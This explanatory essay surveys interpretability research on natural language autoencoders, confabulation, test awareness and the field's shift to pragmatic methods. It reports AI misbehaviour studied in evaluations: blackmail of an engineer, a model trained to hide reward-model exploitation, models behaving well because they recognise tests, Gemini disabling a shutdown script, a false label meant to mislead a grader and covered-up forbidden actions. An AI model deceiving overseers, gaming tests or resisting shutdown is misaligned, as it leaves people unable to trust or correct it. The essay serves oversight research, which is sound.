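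These are good results, but the lens produces only a list of words, and the person reading it has to decide what they mean. "Fake" could belong to "this is fake", "this isn't fake" or "the user is worried about fakes". The lens supports the narrower but precise claim that these activations, on average, make the model more likely to say "fake". In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. The improved lens that Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe sorts activations into clusters and largely discards those that produce poor lists.

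### How an autoencoder comes to write English

Anthropic's other tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), does return sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe it as a pair of models that turn activations into English and back again. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses activations into a code and then rebuilds them from it, but the code is a few paragraphs of prose.

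The researchers start with three copies of one language model. They leave the first copy, the target, unchanged and record its activations at one layer for one fragment of text. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation in four or five short passages. The software inserts the recorded activations into this prompt where a word's embedding would normally go. The third copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activations came from. It receives only the description and estimates the recorded activations from it.

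The loss is the squared difference between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones, averaged over many activations. To make it easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the loss of a lazy reconstructor that always gives the average activation:

share of variance explained = 1 − loss / loss of the lazy reconstructor

The lamp can show what this score rewards. Suppose a verbaliser notes only whether both switches are up. (Real NLAs also rescale the activations, which doesn't matter here.)

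| Switches up | Activations | Note in English | Note in a private code | Rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | "Not both up" | "Dog" | (0.67, 0) |
| Only the first | (1, 0) | "Not both up" | "Dog" | (0.67, 0) |
| Only the second | (1, 0) | "Not both up" | "Dog" | (0.67, 0) |
| Both | (2, 1) | "Both up" | "Cat" | (2, 1) |

For "not both up", the best reconstructor outputs the average of the three cases that phrase covers. Its loss is about 0.17, compared with 0.69 for the lazy reconstructor, so the notes explain 76% of the variance. But the notes in private code also explain 76%, as long as the reconstructor has learned what "dog" and "cat" stand for.

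Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves in general that if someone consistently swaps the meanings of words, and the reconstructor learns to undo the swap, every reconstruction score stays the same. A high score therefore can't show that the words mean what an English reader takes them to mean.

Anthropic's NLAs don't seem to use a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the scores fell only slightly. That would be hard to explain if the words had private meanings unrelated to their ordinary ones.

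The software trains the reconstructor by calculating how each weight affects the loss and adjusting the weights to reduce it. It can't do this for the verbaliser, because the verbaliser's output is made of whole words, which can't change by tiny amounts, so it uses reinforcement learning instead. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one. The software then makes the descriptions that led to better reconstructions more likely in future. A penalty limits how far the verbaliser's writing moves from its initial style.

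### Where the style comes from

That initial style came from another model, Claude Opus 4.5. A fresh copy of the target has never received activations in place of a word and writes nonsense when it does, so the researchers first trained both copies on text that Opus 4.5 had written.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus snippets of ordinary text, cut off at random points, and no activations. They asked it for the four or five features that a language model would find most important for predicting what comes next, and told it to focus on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" where the snippet ends. They write that this prompt, reproduced in the paper's appendix, "deliberately leads the witness", because it has Opus imagine a model's internal processing instead of just summarising the text.

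One snippet, about a political purge in sixteenth-century Korea, breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". Opus wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty needed completing, and that an account of a cabinet meeting would probably follow. The verbaliser then learned to produce such text from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. With this training alone, the two models explained 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60–80%.

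The verbaliser was writing short paragraphs about what a model expects before anyone rewarded it for accurate reconstruction. Its descriptions would sound like thoughts whether or not activations resemble sentences, so their style is no evidence of a resemblance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the warm start introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

Anthropic told the public that activations "encode Claude's thoughts" and that the new method "does speak for itself—literally". But the method learned the style of its output from Opus.

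### What the descriptions helped researchers find

The tool has nevertheless been useful. It helped explain why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in the wrong language, as when it answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the model reached the word "vodka", the first plausible cue in the message, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found the same pattern with four other languages and suspected a fault in the training data. There they found prompts that somebody had translated into English without translating the answers. The descriptions could lead the researchers to the right data whether or not they accurately reported the model's thinking.

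In another experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, the NLA's description already referred to a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activations at that point. The edit worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common new endings. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

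The edit may have only made the word "mouse" more likely, without changing any plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to answer this objection with a prompt that asked for an odd number but said even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. They concluded that the description captured a belief. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the edit would have the same effect if the description captured a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

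In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found some of the best evidence that the descriptions can contain information the model doesn't otherwise give. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. They worded each question 32 ways, and with almost every wording, the model guessed better from an NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the text. Its activations evidently held information that it couldn't use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions would add less for a model like that.

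### Suspecting a test

AI companies test models in invented situations, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic reported that NLAs indicated this recognition on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in less than 1% of the real conversations it sampled. In a test of whether Claude would destroy files while coding, the figure was 16%, although Claude never mentioned being tested.

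To get these figures, the researchers took 50 random fragments from each response and described the activations for each. A grading model then looked for references to a test and counted the whole response as aware if it found one. If references turned up at random, about six in every thousand descriptions would be enough for 26% of responses to count as aware. The comparison with real use is more informative because both figures come from the same procedure.

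Nobody can observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect that belief. They steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing, and they rewrote test prompts to look more like real requests. The NLA's figures mostly moved in the expected direction. None of the eleven rewritten tests produced a higher figure than its original, though several of the differences were within the noise.

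These checks show that something in the activations differs between tests and real use. According to Šekrst and Geld, they don't show that the model believes it is being tested, because a representation of artificial wording or benchmark formatting would pass them too. Some of the descriptions for SWE-bench support this reading. One reads "Consistent with swebench task format", which a model could register without suspecting a test. The researchers use the cautious term "NLA-measured awareness" and warn that 20% on this measure doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. In the announcement, this became the claim that Claude suspects it is being tested "more often than it lets on", which suggests that Claude is hiding its suspicions.

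### The auditing game

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden aim, and auditors try to discover it. Here the model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

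To win, the auditor, another Claude model, had to discover that Haiku knew it was exploiting documented biases, not just notice the chocolate. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time. Auditors without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

This is a real improvement on a hard task, although the auditor with the NLA still failed in at least 85% of cases. The result is also harder to apply to an unknown model because the researchers trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor without such earlier work wouldn't know which layer to choose.

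The verbaliser was also a copy of the model being audited. It had the same training, so its weights contained some knowledge of the Oxford study before it received any activations. When it wrote about reward-model bias, it may have drawn partly on that knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found a similar problem in earlier tools that describe activations. On some tasks, the descriptions added nothing to what the describing model could work out from the target's original input. This may not matter to an auditor, who can still use the description as a lead, but a description drawn from the verbaliser's own knowledge is not a reading of the activations.

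Auditors with access to the right data did not need the NLA. Those who could search only the text from the first stage of training often found the invented documents in it almost at once.

### Invented details

An explanation tool confabulates when it produces a plausible but false statement. For example, the NLA's description of the rabbit couplet wrongly attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to the text. Anyone with the transcript can catch this kind of mistake.

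Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is less accurate when its claims are more specific. In the company's tests, the text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% about particular people or things, and 24% about details. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring fragments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for themes and repetition.

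The NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models do worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model check the descriptions against the original texts. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Yet the descriptions were still informative. A language model given only a description and ten possible continuations of the text picked the right one at least 96% of the time.

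One of their examples suggests how both can be true. The source text gave the stage performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but they share a sound with "Grizzell" and show that the text was about to give somebody's real name. A reconstructor can use those clues, even though the names would mislead a person who believed them.

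*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) describes the same effect, in which a reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim. An independent researcher measured it on another Qwen model. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the descriptions did not match the text, but replacing them with others of the same kind lowered the explained share of variance by 22 percentage points, compared with 7 points for rewriting the general topics and style.

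### Starting from false descriptions

If wrong details can carry useful information, an NLA might learn to reconstruct activations from descriptions that are almost entirely false. In a 2026 study that Lek and colleagues cite, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one NLA with the normal warm start and another on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. For example, for a notice about a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

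| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 61% | 33% |
| Variance explained at the end | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim is "plausible" here if a language model judges it true of the text. The NLA with the false start almost caught up with the normal NLA in reconstruction, while 99.3% of its claims remained implausible. The normal NLA lost nearly two-thirds of its plausible claims as its reconstructions improved.

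Reinforcement learning did remove useless text. In a separate run, Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the warm start. It disappeared within 100 rounds of training, because space was limited and a sentence that never varied gave the reconstructor no information. So training an NLA removes its teacher's statements when they don't help reconstruction, but it can keep false ones that do.

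The false start was partly true, however, because Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when it was supposed to lie. The last paragraph of a description, which deals with those words, contributes most to reconstruction. An NLA trained on last paragraphs alone explained 67% of the variance. Zhang and Turner also used a small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard setup for that model, and even their normal NLA was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. Yet the Opus 4.6 NLA explained less of the variance, 61% against 70%, which is another sign that variance explained is a poor guide to truth.

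Researchers disagree about whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat in their Claude NLAs, but Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved in all three open models they trained. The target models, judging methods and amount of training all differed, so either result could be typical.

### Changing the reward

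To reward true statements, the independent researcher added a bonus for each name or number in the description that also appeared in the text. The share of names and numbers that matched rose from 12% to 42%, and reconstruction didn't get worse. But a false sentence would still earn the bonus if it contained a name from the text.

Bazzani and Mossing had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. A notice about a Korean language programme turned into an announcement "involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is hard to get wrong. They had more success applying the reward only briefly at the end. Every ability they measured improved in the first 100 rounds of training, but some later declined, including identifying a book's period.

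Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, the description "north or south" rules out half the possibilities. But it doesn't help a reconstructor that has to give a single answer, because the average of north and south is no direction, so the ordinary reward gives the description no credit. In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a blurred copy of the activation, and the verbaliser is rewarded when its description helps remove the blur, which makes "north or south" useful. Unsupported and contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% for a Qwen model and from 78% to 61% for a Gemma model, while the descriptions stayed about as informative.

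All of these researchers measured truth by comparing claims with the text, which is sensible because the text is available. But nobody needs an NLA to find out what a text says. The tool is interesting for its claims about what the model is doing with the text, and there is no transcript to check those claims against.

### Finding the activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld explain why a better reconstruction score wouldn't settle those claims. They imagine an activation described as a state that occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half of the description identifies the activation, and may be enough for the reconstructor. The reconstruction might be just as good if someone deleted the second half, which explains what the activation does, or replaced it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social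 class.

The same can happen with the lamp. The reconstructor gets (2, 1) directly from the sentence "Both switches are up, because a burglar is in the house."

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the effect was noisy, and they tested only claims about the text. False claims on a related subject also mattered more to reconstruction than unrelated false ones, as one would expect if the score measures closeness more than truth.

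Tests of what readers can learn from the descriptions fit this view. Denamganaï gave language models either NLA descriptions from Qwen2.5-7B or the transcript of a conversation, and asked which of several short accounts of the conversation was true. From a description, these readers could usually tell which of several different conversations it came from. When the false accounts differed from the true one in only a claim or two, the readers scored just 12% with the descriptions and more than 90% with the transcript, on a scale from uninformed guessing (0%) to perfect ranking (100%).

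Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in a prompt had caused the model's answer, which a transcript can't settle. A simple probe could detect this in the activations, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for causes in more natural cases. In one, the open model Gemma misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They gave another AI model many such conversations and asked it whether a proposed change would alter the behaviour. It predicted no better with an NLA than with the conversation alone, and two other tools for reading activations didn't help either. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of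 the changes that altered the behaviour.

Despite these results, the differences between descriptions carry information about the activations, even though much of the wording comes from the warm start and from whatever happens to help the reconstructor. A comparison between many descriptions is therefore more trustworthy than any one sentence. References to testing appear for 26% of programming problems and under 1% of real conversations, and that difference needs an explanation even if every individual description is unreliable.

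Šekrst and Geld propose that researchers test explanatory claims by intervening on the model, report them separately from words that only identify an activation, and publish the error rate for claims that anyone can check. They would treat that rate as the minimum error rate for claims about reasoning. This may be too pessimistic, since a tool could make more errors about names than about reasons, but nobody has shown that one does.

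They also argue that the usual advice to confirm a finding by other means fails where people most need it, because a company that suspects its own model of deception has no known answer to check the finding against. That is a serious difficulty, but the company could still edit the description, steer the model with the difference and see whether the suspicious behaviour changes as the description implies.

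### "The model thought" and "the tool wrote"

Most of the findings above can be stated either as "the model thought X" or as "the tool wrote X, and these checks support it". The second version is longer and less suited to a headline.

| What the tool wrote | What researchers checked | What the check supports |
|---|---|---|
| The line will end with "rabbit" | They edited the description and steered with the difference | The activations at the line break influence the rhyme |
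| The user is really a Russian speaker | They searched the training data | Faulty examples probably taught the model to switch languages |
| The model is using its own answer, 491, and ignoring a rigged calculator's 492 | They traced the computation with an attribution graph | The model's earlier calculation outweighed the calculator's result |
| "This feels like a constructed scenario" | They steered the model, made tests more realistic and compared them with real use | Something in the activations tracks how test-like a situation is |
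| A label in a program is there to mislead a grader | They read the program, whose label "No_macro_used=True" was false | The model added a false label, for a reason that remains a guess |

The claims in the third column are less dramatic, but other people can test them. In the last case, Anthropic reports in its announcement that Claude "was internally thinking about how to avoid detection". That may be true. The false label is certainly suspicious, and an investigator should follow it up.

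Describing a model as having "thought X" encourages people to draw the conclusions they would draw about a person. They may infer that the model could have said X and hid it by keeping quiet, and that it will probably act on X in other situations. They may also infer that if a reliable method of reading its thoughts finds no trace of X, the model didn't think it. Šekrst and Geld worry most about this last inference, because a regulator could treat the absence of a suspicious description as proof of innocence.

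The blackmail test shows why that would be a mistake. In it, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, and it did so more often than the NLA detected awareness. The researchers had sampled only 50 fragments from responses thousands of fragments long, but the NLA found no sign of awareness even in the fragments next to Claude's written statement.

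Suppose that in another run Claude declines to blackmail the engineer, and the NLA outputs "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This output doesn't justify discarding the result or assuming that Claude would have blackmailed a real engineer, as a developer might do after concluding that Claude saw through the test. The developer can reasonably make the scenario more realistic, run it again, and see whether Claude still declines.

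## Understanding as the ability to predict, repair and steer

On one view, people understand a model to the extent that they can predict its behaviour, repair its faults and steer it. A developer who reruns the blackmail test in a more realistic form predicts what Claude will do and then checks the prediction. The developer is no longer trying to read anything, but is doing most of what matters on this view. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved a long way towards it in 2025, and Anthropic's team followed in 2026.

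### Understanding as a skill

Charles Sanders Peirce, the philosopher who founded pragmatism, proposed in "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" (1878) that an idea means no more than the practical effects people would expect from it. Calling a diamond hard, for example, means that most other substances won't scratch it. By the same rule, someone who says that a feature represents deception should be able to name a practical effect, such as catching lies that other methods miss, because the label means nothing without one.

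The philosopher Henk de Regt developed a version of this view for science in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017). He argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, and that a theory is intelligible to people who have the skill to use it. On his account, a feeling of insight is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. One sign of the skill is being able to tell roughly what follows from the theory without an exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can tell at once that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

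De Regt also discusses whether understanding requires a picture. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger complained that Werner Heisenberg's version of quantum mechanics repelled him, partly because nobody could visualise it. Schrödinger's version used waves, and many physicists found it easier to work with, but the two versions turned out to be mathematically equivalent. De Regt concludes that visualising suits some scientists and some problems, but that a theory can be intelligible without it. If he is right, an interpretability researcher who never sees a recognisable feature could still understand a model.

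This account requires more than good results, though. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. They could predict that it would relieve a headache, but had no theory for working out what else it might do. De Regt would say that they knew how to use aspirin but did not yet understand it. Some recent interpretability work also gets good results without such a theory.

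### A task and something to beat

People who treat understanding as a skill can test it. The test needs a task with a result that anyone can measure, and a baseline, which is the simplest method somebody might use instead. For example, an SAE feature that detects 90% of harmful requests would be less impressive if a list of forbidden words detected 92%.

This changes the standard of success. Researchers who thought of the SAE as an instrument for seeing features judged it by how closely it reproduced the activations and how few features it needed, since a sharper, less cluttered picture seemed obviously better. But Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE can reproduce activations well and still miss most of the features. A task that depended on the missing features would have revealed this failure.

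In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the results of using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that were absent from the training examples. They had reason to expect SAEs to do well, because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should rely on harmfulness itself rather than on incidental patterns in the training set, and so should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

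Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did worse than ordinary probes on the activations, which were nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit its training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

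Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. It did worse than a probe trained on the originals, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. The second lamp network shows how this can happen. Its activations (C, D) are (1, 0) when only switch 1 is up and (0, 1) when only switch 2 is up. Suppose an SAE has room for just one entry, (½, ½), and uses it in both cases. The label "exactly one up" fits that entry perfectly, but nobody could tell from the entry which switch is up, as they could from the original activations.

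A single task is weak evidence, but Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 classification datasets. They chose conditions in which SAEs might have an advantage, such as very few examples, wrong labels or one class far outnumbering the other. Adding SAE probes to a researcher's standard classifiers gave no consistent gain. SAEs seemed promising for finding faults in datasets, but simple methods found similar faults. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers write that they "were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" and that the improvements disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

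### A steering contest

People hoped SAEs would steer models as well as detect concepts. AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Stanford published in January 2025, tested both. It used hundreds of concepts and two of Google's open Gemma models. In the steering test, each method had to make a model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appeared, whether the answer followed the instruction and whether it read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, a kind of average that is zero if any grade is zero, so a model that only repeated the concept's name would score zero.

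| Method | Steering, from 0 to 2 | Detection, from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Using a prompt | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| A small edit to the activations, trained for each concept | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| The difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| An SAE feature | 0.17 | 0.70 |

Asking a model to mention a concept was the most effective way to make it do so. Even a subtraction worked better than sparse autoencoders (SAEs), although the concepts came from the labels of an SAE's own features, which should have given SAEs an advantage.

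The comparison also put SAEs at a disadvantage because most of the other methods learned from labelled examples and the SAE didn't. When the Stanford researchers used labelled examples to choose the best SAE feature for each concept, its detection score rose to 0.92, but steering did not improve. Later in 2025 Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov found that the low steering score was partly due to naming features by what activates them. A feature that is active when a text mentions a concept won't necessarily make the model write about that concept. When they chose features by their effect on the output, SAEs steered two to three times better.

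Prompting works best in this comparison because the model is willing to follow instructions. It would be much less useful for getting Claude to stop suspecting a test, since a tester might write "this is not a test" even during one.

### Google DeepMind's change of aims

That problem is the main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), in which the Google DeepMind team announced its change of direction. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail, and found that the rate of such behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them.

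Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with the crudest form of the subtraction method used in AxBench. They took one prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested real use, and steered the model away from the difference between them. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in roughly 8% of cases. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the essay came out, Nanda calls the method "incredibly stupid" and the work really impactful.

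The 8% figure could be misleading, because Sonnet might never have misbehaved outside a test, and something in the vector might have pushed it towards misbehaviour directly. Nanda and colleagues don't believe this happened, but they suggest checking for it. Lindsey's team also found that some vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without producing any blackmail, so a drop in spoken suspicion isn't enough to show what a vector has done.

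Nanda and colleagues give three main reasons for the change. First, recent models do things worth studying, such as suspecting that they are being tested, which was barely observable before 2025. Second, they are disappointed with progress in "ambitious" interpretability, meaning nearly complete reverse-engineering, in their own work as well as other people's. Third, most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour that now matters, in which a large model reasons at length, uses other programs and acts over many steps.

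The disappointment comes partly from models compensating for ablated parts and partly from the persistent error that SAEs leave. In 2024 OpenAI found that when it passed GPT-4's activations through an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks have some legible structure, which explains the main influences on behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. They think nearly all the successes so far concern the legible part.

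They now plan projects around what they call a North Star and a proxy task. The North Star is a goal that would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), such as stopping future models from acting differently in tests. Nobody can measure success at that yet. The proxy task can be measured on a current model, such as suppressing one behaviour that depends on the model suspecting a test. They choose a proxy by asking whether success at it would change their minds about progress towards the goal.

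They apply this to understanding too. A researcher can follow curiosity for a couple of weeks, but should then make a prediction that doesn't depend on interpretability tools. For example, saying that an SAE feature seems from its examples to represent suspicion of tests is weak evidence. Showing that steering with a vector made from test-like prompts increases blackmail is better evidence.

The team also wants researchers to begin with the cheapest method. In one investigation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a setting where it could disable a script that would shut it down. Sometimes it did disable the script, even after a request to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. Nanda and colleagues began by reading the reasoning that Gemini wrote out, which suggested that it was simply confused, because it could not both finish the problems and accept the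 shutdown. They added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, and Gemini always complied. They never looked at an activation. (Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resist even with this instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.)

On de Regt's account, the Gemini case shows more understanding than the Sonnet case, because the researchers had an explanation and used it to predict what would change the behaviour, whereas with Sonnet they only had a way to change it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that the key result with Sonnet "was an application, not about understanding". They describe the new scope as "mechanistic OR interpretability", meaning that work counts if it either uses a model's internals or explains its behaviour.

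SAEs kept a smaller role. According to Nanda, they work well when researchers don't know what they are looking for and need ideas, but do worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already have a concept in mind. Researchers used the natural language autoencoder in a similar way, to get a lead on Claude's replies in the wrong language.

Most of the field had not made this change by the end of 2025. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people were working full-time on pragmatic interpretability, and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering, the older programme.

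### Forensics at Anthropic

A year later, Anthropic's team announced a similar move. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the team's historical aim as "fully understanding the mechanisms" of networks by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now favours research that is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but tools that translate activations into text work well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on them. The team does not consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

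One of Lindsey's reasons complicates the advice to start with the simplest method. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Reading Gemini's reasoning was enough in 2025 because the explanation was written there. As models write down less of their reasoning, reading it becomes a weaker baseline, and a tool that did worse than this baseline in 2025 might do better than it in 2027 without having improved.

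The other reason is that models have caused trouble. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits aimed at real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and says that these create a need for "forensic investigation, root-cause analysis, and legible public communication". The first two terms both carry assumptions. A forensic investigator looks for the cause of something that has already happened, so the image suits known incidents and offers little help with failures that nobody has noticed. It also introduces a standard of proof, which the microscope metaphor lacks. That would be useful if investigators stated in advance what evidence would clear the model.

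"Root cause" is an engineering term that suggests a fault has a single underlying origin. Some faults nearly do, as with the half-translated examples behind Claude's wrong-language replies. But a model might cover up a forbidden action because of a combination of its training, its instructions and a badly designed reward, and removing any one of them might prevent the cover-up. In the network with two identical units, by contrast, either unit is sufficient on its own, so removing one changes nothing.

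The language of inspection has mostly survived the change. Lindsey writes of white-box methods that "inspect the model's internal activations directly" and of investigations that depend on what a model was "thinking", a word Lindsey puts in quotation marks. Anthropic says on the team's web page that its early work mapped internal mechanisms and that it now increasingly applies its methods to real models, but it still promises to find problems that are "hard to see from the outside". The natural language autoencoder mixes the two framings. Anthropic presents it as a way to read activations, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested it against other tools in an auditing game, where good readings counted only if the auditor won.

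### Whether a complex system has readable parts

In their May 2025 AI Frontiers essay, which objected to the comparison with MRI, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had argued that the older aim was a mistake from the start. Their main argument is that large networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of weakly connected parts, and that scientists don't explain such systems part by part. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

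They also note that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, a far smaller model could presumably do the same job. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

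The argument about length rules out a short explanation of everything a model does, but not a short explanation of one behavior, which is usually what people want. A paragraph about badly translated training data explained why Claude answered in Russian, even though it left out nearly everything else about Claude.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about exceptions is harder to answer. A short explanation keeps the general pattern but drops unusual cases, and safety failures tend to be unusual. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that people who try to explain something look for general patterns and may overlook exceptions. They also describe a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, in which researchers spent months finding a group of parts involved in one task. Those parts accounted for less of the model's performance when the researchers changed the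 task's format slightly.

Weather forecasters ignore molecules because variables such as pressure and humidity work better, and they know how these relate to molecules. The comparison with weather therefore shows that the right parts may be larger than the smallest ones, but not that there are no readable parts. Cammarata now holds that even single neurons are mostly readable, although a large model may still use hundreds of thousands of them for one fragment of text.

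Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which also involves looking inside the model. In this method, which Hendrycks helped to develop, researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or suppress them. The Sonnet 4.5 vector is such a pattern, so it supports the method they proposed but counts against their statement that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". When the DeepMind team announced its change, Hendrycks replied in the essay's comments that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable".

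### What a task can miss

The DeepMind essay also drew criticism from the other side. Four days later, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. In the comments on the DeepMind essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to choosing research by its expected usefulness. He argued that Isaac Newton and Charles Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years.

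Newton and Darwin are examples of curiosity that led to discoveries, but nobody lists the people whose curiosity led nowhere. Nanda and colleagues answer that persevering is easier than knowing which ideas deserve it. They accept that part of the field should do open-ended work and say their own team disagrees about how much. Their argument is about what the next researcher should work on, and it depends partly on their belief that advanced AI may be only a few years away.

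A more specific objection is that people can only set tasks for failures they have thought of. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the practice of keeping interpretability's tools while judging them by whether some chosen measure improves. Test awareness is a partial example of the problem. Researchers had predicted it for years, but someone choosing tasks based on how models behaved in 2023 would have been unlikely to include it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that a method can fit the quirks of its task. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do very well on a test made up of such cases but miss more skilful lies.

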